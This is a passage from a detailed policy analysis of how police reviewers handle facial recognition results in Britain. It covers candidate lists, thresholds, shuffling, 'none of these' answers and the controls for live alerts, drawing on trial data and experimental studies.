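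Three-quarters of the searches that used to return somebody no longer did, but it matters a great deal whether those people were the right ones. With the laboratory's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 all the way to 0.90 would have lost about 7% of the true matches. If the same was true of police pictures, most of the lost leads were false. The loss of true matches was probably greater with police pictures, because a poor picture also lowers the right person's score, and a strict threshold then discards true matches along with false ones. The forces would have had to count how many of the lost leads were correct to know. Wilding and Boffey report no such count, only a complaint about the number of leads.

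The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is now in use. The Home Office quotes a success rate of over 99% for the operational setting, which suggests a threshold of 0.80 or lower, because 0.85 found only 97.4%. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a software vendor's account of the inspectorate's findings, reports 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match, well above the old 56%. A looser threshold, better pictures or a fuller gallery could have contributed to the increase.

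A force can also reduce the number of innocent candidates by shrinking the gallery, which includes images that should not be there. Computer Weekly reports that a Scottish review found "hundreds of thousands" of unlawfully retained custody images in the database, while Fraser Sampson, a former biometrics commissioner, said there were probably several million. Deleting three million would cut the expected number of innocent candidates from 19 to 16 without a stricter threshold. Restricting a search to one region or age group would cut that number much further, but would miss an offender who comes from elsewhere or looks younger than he is.

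The planned replacement algorithm may make the choice easier. The Home Office's companion *Summary* (2025) reports that it has settings that combine high search accuracy with no significant demographic variation. Police will still have to use one of those settings, and the Home Office leaves later changes to the settings for police to decide as a matter of operational policy.

### List length

The threshold removes candidates who are not similar enough, and a maximum length removes those too far down the ranking. A system can use either or both. With only a maximum length, every search returns a full list, even a search for someone who has never been in custody.

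Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and Algorithms for Facial Recognition*, tested the effect of list length in two experiments, one with inexperienced reviewers and one with experienced reviewers. With lists of 100 images, both groups picked more wrong people, found the right person less often, took longer and felt less confident than with shorter lists. The size of the effect varied with the operational context.

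Heyer and colleagues also examined response times, which help explain the errors. Reviewers who answered correctly tended to do so quickly, while those who had searched the list without success went on to guess, often wrongly. A longer list therefore makes the right face harder to find and offers more lookalikes to a reviewer who has failed to find it, and experience did not remove the problem.

A long list helps when the right person is ranked far down, which hardly ever happens with good pictures. In the laboratory's 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery, the right image came first 3,510 times and second twice, and in the remaining search the software could not process the picture. A list longer than two would have found nobody else. But the laboratory searched with custody-style portraits, smartphone and digital camera photographs and selfies, so its figures do not show how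 far down the right person falls when the picture is a still from a shop camera. The well-known cases of low-ranked suspects do not show this either. Williams was ranked ninth but was innocent, and the case of the American suspect ranked 319th shows only that police charged somebody from that far down a list.

A force could show the reviewer ten candidates, with the option to open the next ten, and record when the reviewer does so. A match from the second or third page would then carry a warning for the investigating officer, because the reviewer had found no match on the earlier pages. Reviewers would occasionally miss an offender who ranked lower, such as at 40. To find out how often that happens, a force could rerun the original stills from solved cases in which other evidence had identified the offender, and note the offender's rank.

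### Order

Most systems put the highest-scoring face first. The evidence that this influences reviewers comes mainly from fingerprint research. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes a study in which Dror and colleagues (2012) ran unknown fingerprints through an automated search and shuffled the results before giving them to examiners. The first print on the list therefore seemed to be the software's best match, although its position was random. Examiners spent more time on the first print and identified it as a match more often, whether or not it was one.

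Some fingerprint examiners have proposed that systems remove the score and shuffle the candidate list. Stewart and Kukucka suggest doing the same for faces, and also showing the candidates one at a time. Showing them one at a time is an idea from research on eyewitness line-ups, where people who see all the faces together tend to choose whichever looks most like the culprit, even if the culprit is not among them. A reviewer who sees one face at a time has to compare it with the probe image instead of with the other candidates.

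Line-ups also include people whom the police know to be innocent, so a witness who picks one of them is known to be wrong. A candidate list includes no such people, so any choice can look correct. Stewart and Kukucka propose adding some, for example a lookalike who died before the crime. This makes the list longer and gives the reviewer another chance to choose wrongly, but choosing a person known to be innocent cannot lead to an arrest, and the force learns that its reviewer is unreliable.

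### Scores and personal details

A screen can show the similarity score as a number, reduce it to a word such as "match", or leave it out. It can also show what the police know about each candidate. Stewart and Kukucka tested both kinds of information on 149 American adults, who acted as facial examiners in two simulated searches. Each search showed a surveillance picture of a real criminal suspect and three candidates. The candidates were all lookalikes whom the researchers had found online and presumed innocent, so the only correct answer in both searches was "none of them".

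In one search, the researchers randomly assigned scores of 98, 90 and 84 to the three candidates. Participants rated each face's similarity to the suspect on a seven-point scale, and the average ratings were 4.21 for the face scored 98, 3.58 for the face scored 90 and 3.20 for the face scored 84. Yet the scores had no effect on whom they chose. Of the 110 people who picked somebody, 34.5% chose the candidate with the highest score, 31.8% the middle one and 33.6% the lowest.

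The candidate with a score of 98 was also always listed first, so the order could partly explain the difference in ratings. Participants did not choose a candidate more often for having a high score or being listed first, which conflicts with the fingerprint result. They may have compared all the faces properly because there were only three. They also remembered little of what they had read. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors on six true-or-false statements about the candidates. Because participants barely noticed the score, the study is a weak test of how a prominent one would affect their choices.

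In the other search, each candidate had a randomly assigned piece of biography. One had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison when the crime took place, and one had served in the US Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who picked somebody, 51.2% chose the man with the convictions, 26.2% the prisoner and 22.6% the coastguard. Of everyone who did this task, including those who correctly rejected all three, about 29% accused the man with the convictions and 13% the coastguard.

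Twenty-two people chose a man who could not have committed the robbery because he was in prison at the time. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some of them noticed the word "incarcerated" but missed the date, and so counted his imprisonment against him. A force should not assume that details in a candidate's favour will protect him if the reviewer reads them during the comparison.

The results do not show that biographies mislead people more than scores do, because the candidates with biographies were all Black and those with scores were all White. Most participants were White, and people find faces of another race harder to compare, which leaves more room for bias. The participants were also untrained, but experts can be biased too. Stewart and Kukucka cite an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed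 or had an alibi.

Hiding a candidate's criminal record from the reviewer keeps the investigating officer from counting it twice. A man with three robbery convictions may be more likely to have committed a fourth, but the officer will take his record into account anyway. If the record has also swayed the reviewer's judgment of resemblance, it counts again when the officer relies on that judgment. Little is lost by hiding the record, because the officer can still look it up, though the reviewer may waste a few minutes on a candidate whom a prison stay would have ruled out.

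Some details help with the comparison. The reviewer can use the date of the photograph to judge how much ageing to allow for, and a record of a scar or tattoo can explain a difference between two pictures. The screen can show these details during the comparison, and names, convictions and addresses afterwards.

### The cost of hiding rank and score

Rank and score differ from a criminal record because they measure the resemblance that the reviewer is trying to judge. If software puts the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, its ranking is valuable information, and shuffling the list removes it. This is the best argument against shuffling, and it holds for good pictures of people who are in the gallery. But a list that doesn't include the right person also has a top-ranked candidate, so rank indicates who is most likely if one of the candidates is right without helping the reviewer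 decide whether any of them is.

The score does help with that decision. In the laboratory's tests, at a threshold of 0.85, 97.4% of searches for people in the gallery found the right person, and only 0.2% of searches for people not in it returned anyone. If half of all the people police search for are in the gallery, a top candidate above 0.85 is then right more than 99% of the time. In a gallery the size of the national database, the rate of false matches for absent people might rise from 0.2% to about 20%, and a top candidate above 0.85 would be right about five times in six. Hiding the score would deprive reviewers of useful information, but reviewers who see it can easily mistake a five-in-six chance for certainty.

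Shuffling also makes reviews longer. Suppose the right person is on a list of ten and the reviewer stops on finding him. He is usually first in a ranked list but on average between fifth and sixth in a shuffled one, so the reviewer makes about four and a half extra comparisons. The Metropolitan Police ran 31,078 searches of the national database in 2023–24, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner. If each comparison took a minute and the right person were on every list, shuffling would add at most about 2,300 hours of work a year, or one and a half full-time jobs. With lists of 50, it would add nearly eight jobs. Shuffling is therefore practical if the list is short, and a short list still uses the software's ranking to select which ten faces to include.

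A system that hides the score during the comparison should also hide any verdict, such as the label "possible match", and present the faces simply as people to compare. In a study by Mueller and colleagues, volunteers who saw only a verdict accepted more strangers as matches than those who saw both a verdict and a score.

Stewart and Kukucka describe a compromise in which the software withholds its results until the reviewer has recorded a decision. In the robbery example, the operator would compare the still with ten shuffled faces and record which one matches, or that none does, before the screen showed the ranks and scores. If the operator chose the face the software ranked first, the two judgements agree and neither has influenced the other. If the operator chose the one ranked ninth, or nobody, the disagreement is a reason to look again. The operator may change the answer, but the system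 keeps both versions.

This sequence does not remove the bias. Hua and colleagues used it with single pairs of faces, and volunteers who had been guessing still switched to the software's wrong answers a third of the time. But it does provide a first answer that the software did not influence, and a record of every change. A switch from "nobody" to the top-ranked face needs the closest examination, because automation bias would produce that change. The operator could also have looked again and correctly recognized a face they had missed, so the investigating officer needs to see both answers and the reason for the change, not just the final match.

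## Letting reviewers record that nobody matches

A short, shuffled list can still lead police to the wrong person if the robber isn't on it. One of the ten faces will look most like him, and a reviewer who expects to find him may pick that one. The reviewer needs a way to answer that nobody matches, and the force has to accept that answer as an ordinary result.

### Why a search returns lookalikes

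The software ranks the gallery by similarity, so one image always comes first, even when the person is not in the gallery. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* that the score alone does not reliably show whether the person is there. Some searches return no photographs, as Garvie (2023) notes, but in a gallery of millions a few strangers may score above even a strict threshold.

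Larger galleries also produce closer lookalikes. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) searched for eight men in galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 police mugshots, none of which showed the men themselves. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the top-ranked stranger's similarity to the man being sought averaged 0.18 in the smallest gallery, 0.25 in the middle one and 0.41 in the largest. The researchers then put each stranger in a line-up with five less similar men and showed the six photographs, one at a time, to students who had just learned the sought man's face.

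In nearly 60% of line-ups with strangers from the two smaller galleries, the students correctly answered that the man was absent. With strangers from the largest gallery, that fell to 37.5%, and the share who picked the stranger rose from about 8% to 20%. A reviewer has both pictures on the screen and should do better than someone working from memory. But the Police National Database is about 800 times the size of the largest gallery in the experiment, so its lookalikes are probably even closer.

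Suppose the robber has never been in custody but his brother has. A reviewer who looks for the face most like the robber's will probably pick the brother. This is a relative judgment, and it produces a name from any list, even if the robber isn't on it. In an absolute judgment, the reviewer decides whether the brother is the man in the still, and a clear difference in ear shape may be enough to reject him.

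Eyewitnesses seem to rely on relative judgments. *Modeling Face Similarity in Police Lineups* reports that they respond to how much one face stands out from the others in the line-up. A ranked list encourages a reviewer to do the same, although first place means only that no other image scored higher. *Eyewitness Identification Decisions and Metacognition* proposes a "presence-first" line-up, in which the witness decides whether the culprit is there before choosing a face.

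### The answers on the screen

INTERPOL's *Facial Recognition* describes how its officers compare the images by hand and record "Potential candidate", "No candidate" or "Inconclusive". On a police candidate list, the equivalents would be choosing a face, answering "none of these" and answering "cannot tell".

"None of these" should mean that the reviewer has compared every face shown and rejected each one. It should take as many clicks as choosing a face, and the button should sit beside the candidates, not in a menu or below the last row. If either answer requires a written reason, both should, or a tired reviewer can save time by picking somebody. Heyer and colleagues found that reviewers who had searched a list without success went on to guess, so the button should appear on every page of results, allowing reviewers to stop as early as the first.

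"Cannot tell" is for a reviewer who can neither accept a face nor rule it out, perhaps because a hood hides the ears. The reviewer should record which face is in doubt and what the picture doesn't show. The operator can then ask for another still or send the comparison to a specialist. The investigating officer should not be given a name at this point, because the officer could easily treat "cannot tell" as a weak match.

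The list should open with no face selected or enlarged beside the probe image. A preselected face makes the reviewer start with one suspect and look for reasons to reject them. If that face is the software's first choice, preselecting it also reveals the ranking that shuffling the list was meant to hide.

The screen should also warn that the person may not be in the database. Reviewers may stop reading a notice that appears on every search, so a warning based on the search results would be more useful. Bhatta and colleagues propose one that uses the top-ranked person's other photographs. Those photographs should also rank near the top if the software has found the right person, but much lower if it has found a stranger with a similar beard or expression, because the stranger won't look that way in all of them.

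In Bhatta and colleagues' first test, on mugshots of white women, the gallery held two photographs of each person. When the top two results were photographs of the same person, the woman in the probe image was in the gallery about 85% of the time, compared with half the time across all searches. In the other 15% of these cases, she was not in the gallery and both photographs were of a stranger. The full method uses the ranks of three more photographs of the top-ranked person, so it cannot help with a candidate who has only one custody picture. It worked on blurred and low-resolution pictures with newer algorithms, but not with the older one they tried. A force could use it to make the warning more prominent on doubtful searches, but not to reassure reviewers about the others.

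How a force treats a "none of these" answer matters as much as providing the button. In 2024, forces complained about a stricter threshold because fewer searches returned a possible match. If a force judges searches by how many return a possible match, its reviewers have a reason to pick somebody. The force should record "none of these" as a completed review, give the reviewer the same credit as for a match, and reopen the search only if a better picture or new information arrives.

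Some procedures require another search when reviewers find no match. IDEMIA (2025), a supplier of face recognition software, reproduces one such workflow, from the World Economic Forum, in a position paper on police investigations. If the experts recognise nobody, another expert runs the search again from the beginning. This may find an offender whom the first reviewer missed, but it also gives a second person the chance to choose a stranger. If reviewers wrongly choose somebody on 30% of lists that don't include the offender, and their errors are independent, two attempts will produce a wrong choice in 51% of those searches (1 − 0.7²). The workflow guards against this by requiring two more experts, who aren't told of the choice, to reach the same conclusion. A force that cannot spare those two experts should not adopt the repeat search.

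### What line-up research supports

Stewart and Kukucka recommend reminding reviewers that the perpetrator may not be on the list, citing research on similar instructions to eyewitnesses. The idea is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from people trying to remember a face, as does the evidence for showing candidates one at a time.

*Face Matching Lineups* (Yuen, 2024) is a closer test, which used line-ups for comparing pictures. In an online experiment, 541 students compared stills from staged crime videos with police-style photographs. They saw one photograph beside the still on half of the trials and six on the other half. The students knew that a suspect might or might not be guilty. When they saw six photographs, they also had a button to record that none matched the perpetrator.

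The perpetrator was missing from half of the six-face line-ups, and the students chose an innocent person from 59% of these despite a visible button and a warning. When the perpetrator was present, they chose correctly 65% of the time, chose someone else 22% of the time and rejected everyone 13% of the time. One reason for the wrong choices may be that the practice line-up contained the perpetrator, which could have led the students to expect a match.

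Other experiments point the same way. The students tested by White and colleagues could also answer that the person was absent, yet they got more than half of all their lists wrong. In both of Stewart and Kukucka's searches, "none of them" was the right answer, but only 25% of participants chose it in one and 44% in the other. All of these people could give that answer, so the experiments cannot show how much worse they would have done without it. No published study appears to have tested the button in police software by comparing reviewers who have it with reviewers who don't, so nobody knows how many false matches it prevents. The main argument for it is that a reviewer needs somewhere to record a correct answer.

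The evidence for showing candidates one at a time is mixed. In Yuen's experiment, students accepted a single non-matching face 20% of the time, compared with 59% for line-ups of six. But someone who accepted each face 20% of the time, independently, would accept at least one of the six in 74% of line-ups (1 − 0.8⁶). The comparison is also slightly biased against single faces, because half of them were matches, which made "same person" much more likely to be the right answer than it was for any one face among six.

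Letting the reviewer see the faces together may also help. Yuen describes a theory that eyewitnesses who see a whole line-up learn to ignore the features everyone in it shares. If all ten candidates have shaved heads and heavy brows, those features don't help to pick out the robber, but a reviewer who sees only one candidate may give them too much weight. The students studied by Argueta and colleagues made their errors even though they saw every photograph separately.

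A sensible compromise is to show each candidate beside the probe image, have the reviewer mark it as a match, not a match or uncertain, and then let the reviewer see the whole list. Witnesses may have to decide on each face without going back, because seeing more faces can change their memory. A reviewer works from images that stay on the screen, so there is little reason to forbid a second look.

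Recording a decision on every face also keeps information that a single choice loses. After the students' first answer, Yuen asked them to rate their confidence that each face they had not chosen was someone else. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfectly separating guilty from innocent suspects, these ratings raised the line-up's score from 0.79 to 0.83. Single comparisons scored 0.85. If other evidence later points to a candidate the reviewer rejected, the investigating officer can see how firm that rejection was.

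### What fewer false choices are worth

The benefit of a better "none of these" control depends on how often the person is on the list. In an invented example, the person is on 900 of 2,000 lists (45%). Reviewers choose the correct face on 70% of those 900 lists, a wrong face on 10% and nobody on 20%. On the other 1,100 lists, where any face they choose is wrong, they choose one 30% of the time.

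| Case | Correct choices | Wrong choices, person on list | Wrong choices, person absent | Share of choices that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 630 | 90 | 330 | 40% |
| Wrong choices on target-absent lists halved | 630 | 90 | 165 | 29% |
| The same, with correct choices down from 70% to 60% | 540 | 90 | 165 | 32% |

Reviewers with a 30% rate of false choices would do much better than Yuen's students, but 40% of the names they forwarded would still be wrong. Halving the false-choice rate to 15% would remove 165 wrong names and lower the share that are wrong to 29%.

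The last row allows for a likely loss of correct matches. Yuen notes that reforms to eyewitness line-ups sometimes reduce correct identifications along with mistaken ones, and a control that makes reviewers more willing to answer "none of these" could do the same. In this row, the force loses 90 correct matches and avoids 165 wrong ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the crime and on what happens to a wrong name later. The remaining names are still more reliable than before, and would be as long as the rate of correct choices stayed above 42.5%.

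The trade-off looks better when the right person is seldom on the list. White and colleagues point out that this is the case in many forensic and security uses. If the right person is on only 10% of lists and nothing else changes, 80% of reviewers' choices are wrong to begin with. A control that halved the false choices on lists without that person would reduce this only to 67%, or two wrong names for every right one.

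### Adding faces known to be innocent

The comparison with eyewitness line-ups is limited because a line-up can reveal mistakes that a candidate list does not. A witness who picks a filler, someone known to be innocent, has clearly made an error. Stewart and Kukucka quote a description of a line-up containing only suspects as "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer". A candidate list has the same problem, since every face on it is a potential suspect and a wrong choice looks just like a successful search.

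Police often add fillers too late to test the reviewer. *Witness-Washing Facial Recognition Technology* (Rouse, 2025) describes the usual American practice, in which an officer selects one of the search results and then shows a witness that person's photograph among fillers. The fillers can expose a witness who guesses, but they don't test the officer's choice. Rouse also argues that the other people on the candidate list can help the defence, because any of them might be the real offender. The force should therefore keep the whole list, including the faces the reviewer rejected.

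Yuen's results show that the accuracy of identifications depends heavily on whether the other faces are suspects or fillers. If all six people are counted as suspects, as on a candidate list, only 54% of the students' identifications were correct, or about 45% when the wrong choices they made with the perpetrator present are included. If only one of the six is counted as a suspect and the other five as equally plausible fillers, 85% of the identifications of a suspect were correct, slightly better than the 82% for single faces. Both calculations use the same answers from the students, but in the second, some wrong choices that would have counted as identifications of a suspect fell on fillers instead.

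An earlier fingerprint experiment by Quigley-McBride and Wells, which Yuen summarises, found the same effect. Fillers reduced false identifications of suspects and slightly reduced correct ones, but people did not reject the whole set more often. Fillers therefore cannot replace a "none of these" answer.

A force could replace the two lowest-ranked of ten candidates with fillers, without telling the reviewer which they are. If all ten faces were equally likely to be chosen by mistake, a fifth of the wrong choices on target-absent lists would fall on a filler. In the starting case above, that is 66 of the 330, and the force could estimate that there were four undetected wrong choices for each one it detected. However, the replacement would occasionally remove an offender who ranked ninth or tenth, which is more likely with a poor probe image.

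Fillers who look enough like the person in the probe image are hard to find. Yuen's six-face line-ups had only about three plausible faces on average. With that number, the share of correct identifications fell to 74%, below the result for single faces. Argueta and colleagues took their fillers from lower down the ranking, and the stranger from the largest gallery was chosen more than twice as often as the average filler. If the two fillers on a police list were equally weak, they would receive about 31 of the 330 wrong choices instead of 66, and the force would underestimate its reviewers' errors by about half. People who died before the crime would make safe fillers, but their photographs form a much smaller gallery than the national database, so the lookalikes would be weaker.

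## Override controls for live alerts and single matches

A live alert gives the reviewer one watchlist image instead of a list, so there is no filler whose selection would reveal a guess. The reviewer can only accept the match or override it, often within seconds, while the person is walking away. The reviewer has the same two options with a number-plate alert or a phone check that returns a single candidate.

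### From the alert to the identity check

Suppose a man walks past a camera van and his face scores just above the threshold against a photograph of someone wanted for assault. The operator in the van sees the image from the camera beside the watchlist photograph, and officers further along the street get the same two images on a phone. If somebody judges the match credible, an officer has to find the man in the crowd, stop him and ask who he is. An identity document or a mobile fingerprint scanner usually shows whether he is the wanted person.

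A matched person walking at 1.4 metres a second reaches an officer five metres beyond the camera in under four seconds, and one 20 metres beyond it in about 14. During trials at Stratford in 2018, the Metropolitan Police put officers directly beneath the cameras or a few metres behind them, which left the control room almost no time to decide. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, argue for placing officers where the reviewer has more time, even if officers then lose more people in the crowd.

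The street officer's screen should show the whole person as well as the face. In one Soho trial just before Christmas, the camera caught only a man's face and the tablets failed, so the operators had to describe him to colleagues in Leicester Square as a blond man in his twenties, and nobody found him.

A reviewer with only seconds to compare two faces should look first for differences that the passage of time cannot explain. Officers in Soho quickly rejected two alerts because the person was the wrong sex. Age is a weaker reason to reject, because the watchlist photograph may be old. Officers in the van were about to dismiss that day's only correct match over an age difference, but a colleague had already left to make the stop.

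The identity check also has to establish that the person is still wanted. In Romford, the software correctly recognised someone whose case the courts had already dealt with, and officers stopped that person unnecessarily.

### What happened to 46 alerts

Fussey and Murray observed the last six of the force's ten trial deployments, between June 2018 and February 2019, and tracked each alert to its outcome.

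| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts from the software | 46 |
| Alerts that officers could act on | 42 |
| Rejected by officers | 16 |
| Attempted stops | 26 |
| Lost in the crowd | 4 |
| Identity checks | 22 |
| Wrong person | 14 |
| Right person | 8 |

Three of the four excluded alerts came before the street teams were in place, and the fourth repeated an earlier alert for the same person.

Even if all 16 rejected alerts were false, officers caught only 16 of the 30 false alerts with known outcomes (53%). Untrained volunteers in a study by Edakoth and colleagues caught 79% of the hardest false matches, though under much easier conditions.

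Officers accepted the first seven alerts they could act on, and six of those were wrong. At their briefings, one officer had told them that human judgement was critical, but they had also heard that the system was "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist. From the eighth alert onwards they rejected nearly half, which Fussey and Murray attribute partly to growing confidence in their own judgement.

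The algorithm and cameras have improved since then, so the error counts are mainly of historical interest. But how officers' rejections failed to prevent a stop is still relevant to designers of the controls.

### Reject, hold, stand down and stop

**Reject** should close the alert on every device at once. In the last Romford trial, the control room and the street officers received alerts at the same moment, and the officers' phones also showed matches that scored below the threshold. Street officers themselves decided to intervene on at least five alerts. Two of these led to the arrest of wanted people. The other three were wrong. The control room discarded them, but in at least one case the stop had already begun. In that case, five plainclothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old boy in school uniform and led him by the wrists into a side street.

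The street officers used their phones to overrule rejections but never to overturn a decision to stop somebody, although the force had intended the phones as a second check on those decisions. A force therefore needs to settle who can start a stop. Cumbria Police, in its 2026 procedures, gives the decision to the officer on the street, with the operator's support as needed. That officer has the better view of the person, but the operator may have the better view of the images. A sensible rule would let either reject an alert but require both to agree before a stop.

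**Hold** should tell officers to keep the person in view without approaching while someone rechecks the match. The trials had no such instruction. To save time, operators sometimes radioed a description while they were still deliberating, and each time officers attempted a stop, even when the operators later rejected the match. When people in the van disagreed, the working rule was to intervene, whereas with a hold control officers would keep observing. The hold should expire after a minute or so and close the alert, because an officer who has followed someone for several streets will find it hard to let them go.

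**Stand down** recalls officers who are on their way. The system should send this message to every device and show the operator who has acknowledged it, because radios repeatedly failed inside the van during two of the trials. If an officer has begun talking to the person, standing down means explaining the mistake and ending the conversation. An officer who disagrees after seeing the face up close should be able to change the rejection back to a hold. One of the arrests in Romford came from an alert that staff in the van had rejected, and making rejections final would have prevented it.

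**Stop** ends the alerts for the whole deployment. Officers should be able to use it without first proving that the software is at fault. Failed radios are reason enough, since nobody can then tell a colleague to stop pursuing a match. In one Soho trial, the radio and tablets failed and an officer ran after a match on foot. It was the wrong person, and a later comparison of the two pictures showed important differences.

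A second false alert on the same day is another reason to stop, because it probably means that something is wrong with a camera, the threshold or the watchlist, unless the same lookalike has walked past twice. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, more than 470,000 people passed its fixed cameras in Croydon during 24 operations, or about 20,000 per operation. At the force's recent rate of roughly one false alert in 330,000 faces, two or more would occur by chance in only about one operation in 600.

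### When nobody answers

In some designs, a stop goes ahead unless a reviewer rejects the alert in time. In others, officers do not approach anyone until a reviewer has confirmed the match. In practice, the Romford phones followed the first design, because officers could act while staff in the van were still deliberating.

The two designs differ most when a reviewer does not answer an alert, perhaps because the radio has failed or two alerts have arrived together. Suppose 90% of alerts are correct and reviewers fail to answer 20 out of 100. If officers may act unless a reviewer objects, they stop all 20 people, two of whom are innocent. If officers must wait for a reviewer to confirm the match, they stop none of the 20 and miss 18 wanted people.

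That is a lot to give up to spare two people a conversation, and it is the best argument for letting silence count as acceptance. But less is lost if an unanswered alert becomes a hold, because officers can keep the person in view until somebody has looked at the pictures. Requiring confirmation also makes a named person responsible for each stop. When silence counts as acceptance, the record doesn't show whether the operator studied the faces and agreed or was dealing with another alert. At the time of the trials, data protection law generally barred significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A stop based on an alert that no reviewer has examined comes close to that, even if a human officer makes the stop.

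An officer can tap "confirm" out of habit, but requiring confirmation still prevents a dead battery or a busy channel from causing a stop.

### Making rejection as easy as acceptance

The accept and reject buttons should be the same size, sit side by side and take one tap each. If officers must enter a reason to reject an alert but not to accept it, an officer with four seconds left to decide will accept. The system can ask for reasons afterwards, in equal detail for both decisions. Rejection should not need a supervisor's approval unless acceptance does too.

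An officer also has more to fear from wrongly rejecting a match than from wrongly accepting one. When an officer accepts a match that turns out to be a stranger, the officer apologises and the stranger goes home. But if the officer rejects a wanted rapist who then attacks again, an inquiry will identify who made the decision. Equal accept and reject buttons cannot remove that pressure, so the force has to tell officers in advance that it will not treat an honest rejection as a failure.

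A force that advertises a low false alert rate may have a reason to discourage officers from rejecting alerts, because rejections can raise the rate it publishes. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* has separate columns for confirmed and unconfirmed false alerts. If an officer dismisses an alert without speaking to the person, it would presumably count as an unconfirmed false alert.

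### Recent figures and the dispute over counting

False alerts have become very rare in the figures that British forces publish.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 962 |
| Croydon fixed cameras, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 1 | 173 |
| London railway trial, reported September 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | none directly |
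| Greater Manchester, seven deployments, November to December 2025 | about 135,000 | 0 | 14 |

The London row comes from the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), and the railway row from Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026). The Met's later statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, reports 12 false alerts in a year, again from more than three million faces.

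Of the ten people in the London row, four were never stopped, and officers spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. So review prevented at most four wrong stops, and fewer if officers lost sight of some of those people. Eight of the ten were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Its significance depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about one time in 18, and if 30% were, about one time in 600.

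The force also states that nobody has been arrested as a result of a false alert. But Fussey and Murray recorded a false alert in Soho in December 2018 that led to an arrest after a fingerprint check showed the person was wanted for something else. The force's claim is true only if the other offence counts as the sole cause of the arrest.

Campaigners and police have long disagreed about how to calculate the rate of false alerts. In 2018 Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, divided false alerts by all alerts and calculated that 98% of police matches nationally were wrong. Others divide by all the faces scanned, which gives a tiny percentage. Both calculations are legitimate. In London's 2024–25 figures, a passer-by's risk of a false alert was 0.0003% of faces scanned. About 0.5% of alerts were false, which is the figure an officer needs when judging how far to trust the alert on the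 screen.

Who should decide that an alert was false is harder to settle. Reviewers of the South Wales trials counted an alert as false if the operators judged it to be wrong, so their method misses any error that operators accept. By that method, 38% of the 42 London alerts were false. It gives a rate of zero at Stratford, where officers accepted all five alerts they could act on, even though identity checks then showed that all five were wrong.

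Fussey and Murray therefore counted only the matches that an identity check had settled, of which 64% were wrong. Their method also has a gap, because it leaves out the 20 alerts that officers rejected or could not pursue. A force can avoid most of the dispute by publishing the figures for every step. The Greater Manchester register comes close to this. It lists 47 alerts in the seven deployments, 44 confirmed as true and three listed as true without confirmation. It gives no outcome for those three, so their classification seems to rest on someone's comparison of the pictures.

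Arrest counts are also in dispute. *England*, an article by the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, reports 44 arrests from 1.7 million scans across London in the first four months of 2026. That is hard to reconcile with 173 arrests in six months from the Croydon cameras alone. Statewatch asked for the full evaluation of the Croydon pilot, and the force replied that its next annual report would cover the project.

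### When false alerts are rare

As software produces fewer false alerts, reviewers find it harder to catch the ones that remain. Croydon had one false alert in 24 operations, so an officer who worked one operation a week would see a false alert about twice a year. Every alert the officer accepts in between is correct, so the officer comes to expect a match. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that it affects professionals as well as volunteers.

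In their own experiments, the expectation formed quickly. The volunteers judged each pair of faces first without the software's answer and then with it. One group of 54 saw a score, and another group of 56 saw only a verdict. The two groups were equally good at telling faces apart, and the software's help improved both by about the same amount. The people who saw only verdicts began to lean towards "match" within the first 40 pairs, even in the answers they gave before seeing the verdict, and this lean lasted. The people who saw scores moved in that direction later and less.

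The scores also affected volunteers' confidence. When a score was close to the threshold, volunteers hardly changed their first answer. Those who saw only a verdict gained the same amount of confidence whether the pair was easy or difficult for the software. Mueller and colleagues recommend always showing the score.

The advice to hide scores applies to candidate lists, where a reviewer has time to record an unaided answer first. A reviewer of a live alert already knows that the software has reported a match, so hiding the score would conceal only how close it was to the threshold. The screen could show how far the score is above the threshold instead of a percentage, which looks like a probability.

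The London trials give this some support. All nine people whom officers wrongly stopped in Soho and Romford had scores of 0.60 or lower, while six of the eight correct matches scored higher. A threshold just above 0.60, instead of the 0.55 the force used, would have prevented all nine stops but missed two correct matches. The experimental evidence is weaker. Carragher and Hancock found no extra benefit from adding a score to a verdict, although their volunteers could answer only "same" or "different". The software in the study by Mueller and colleagues never made a mistake, so the study could not test whether scores help people catch mistakes.

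### What an override costs

Rejecting an alert is useful only if it is more likely to spare an innocent person than to lose a wanted one, or if stopping an innocent person is much worse than missing a wanted one. In the highest score band of the 2026 experiment, volunteers accepted 67% of true alerts and 21% of false ones.

| Result of review | 90 true alerts, 10 false | 10 true alerts, 90 false |
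|---|---|---|
| True alerts kept | 60 | 7 |
| False alerts kept | 2 | 19 |
| True alerts lost | 30 | 3 |
| False alerts rejected | 8 | 71 |
| Share of kept alerts that are true | 97% | 26% |

Review is clearly worthwhile when most alerts are false, because it prevents more than 20 wrong stops for each wanted person it causes police to miss. When most alerts are true, it causes police to miss nearly four wanted people for each wrong stop it prevents. These rates come from pairs chosen to be difficult, so reviewers should do better on ordinary alerts, but review will still prevent fewer wrong stops per wanted person missed as false alerts become rarer.

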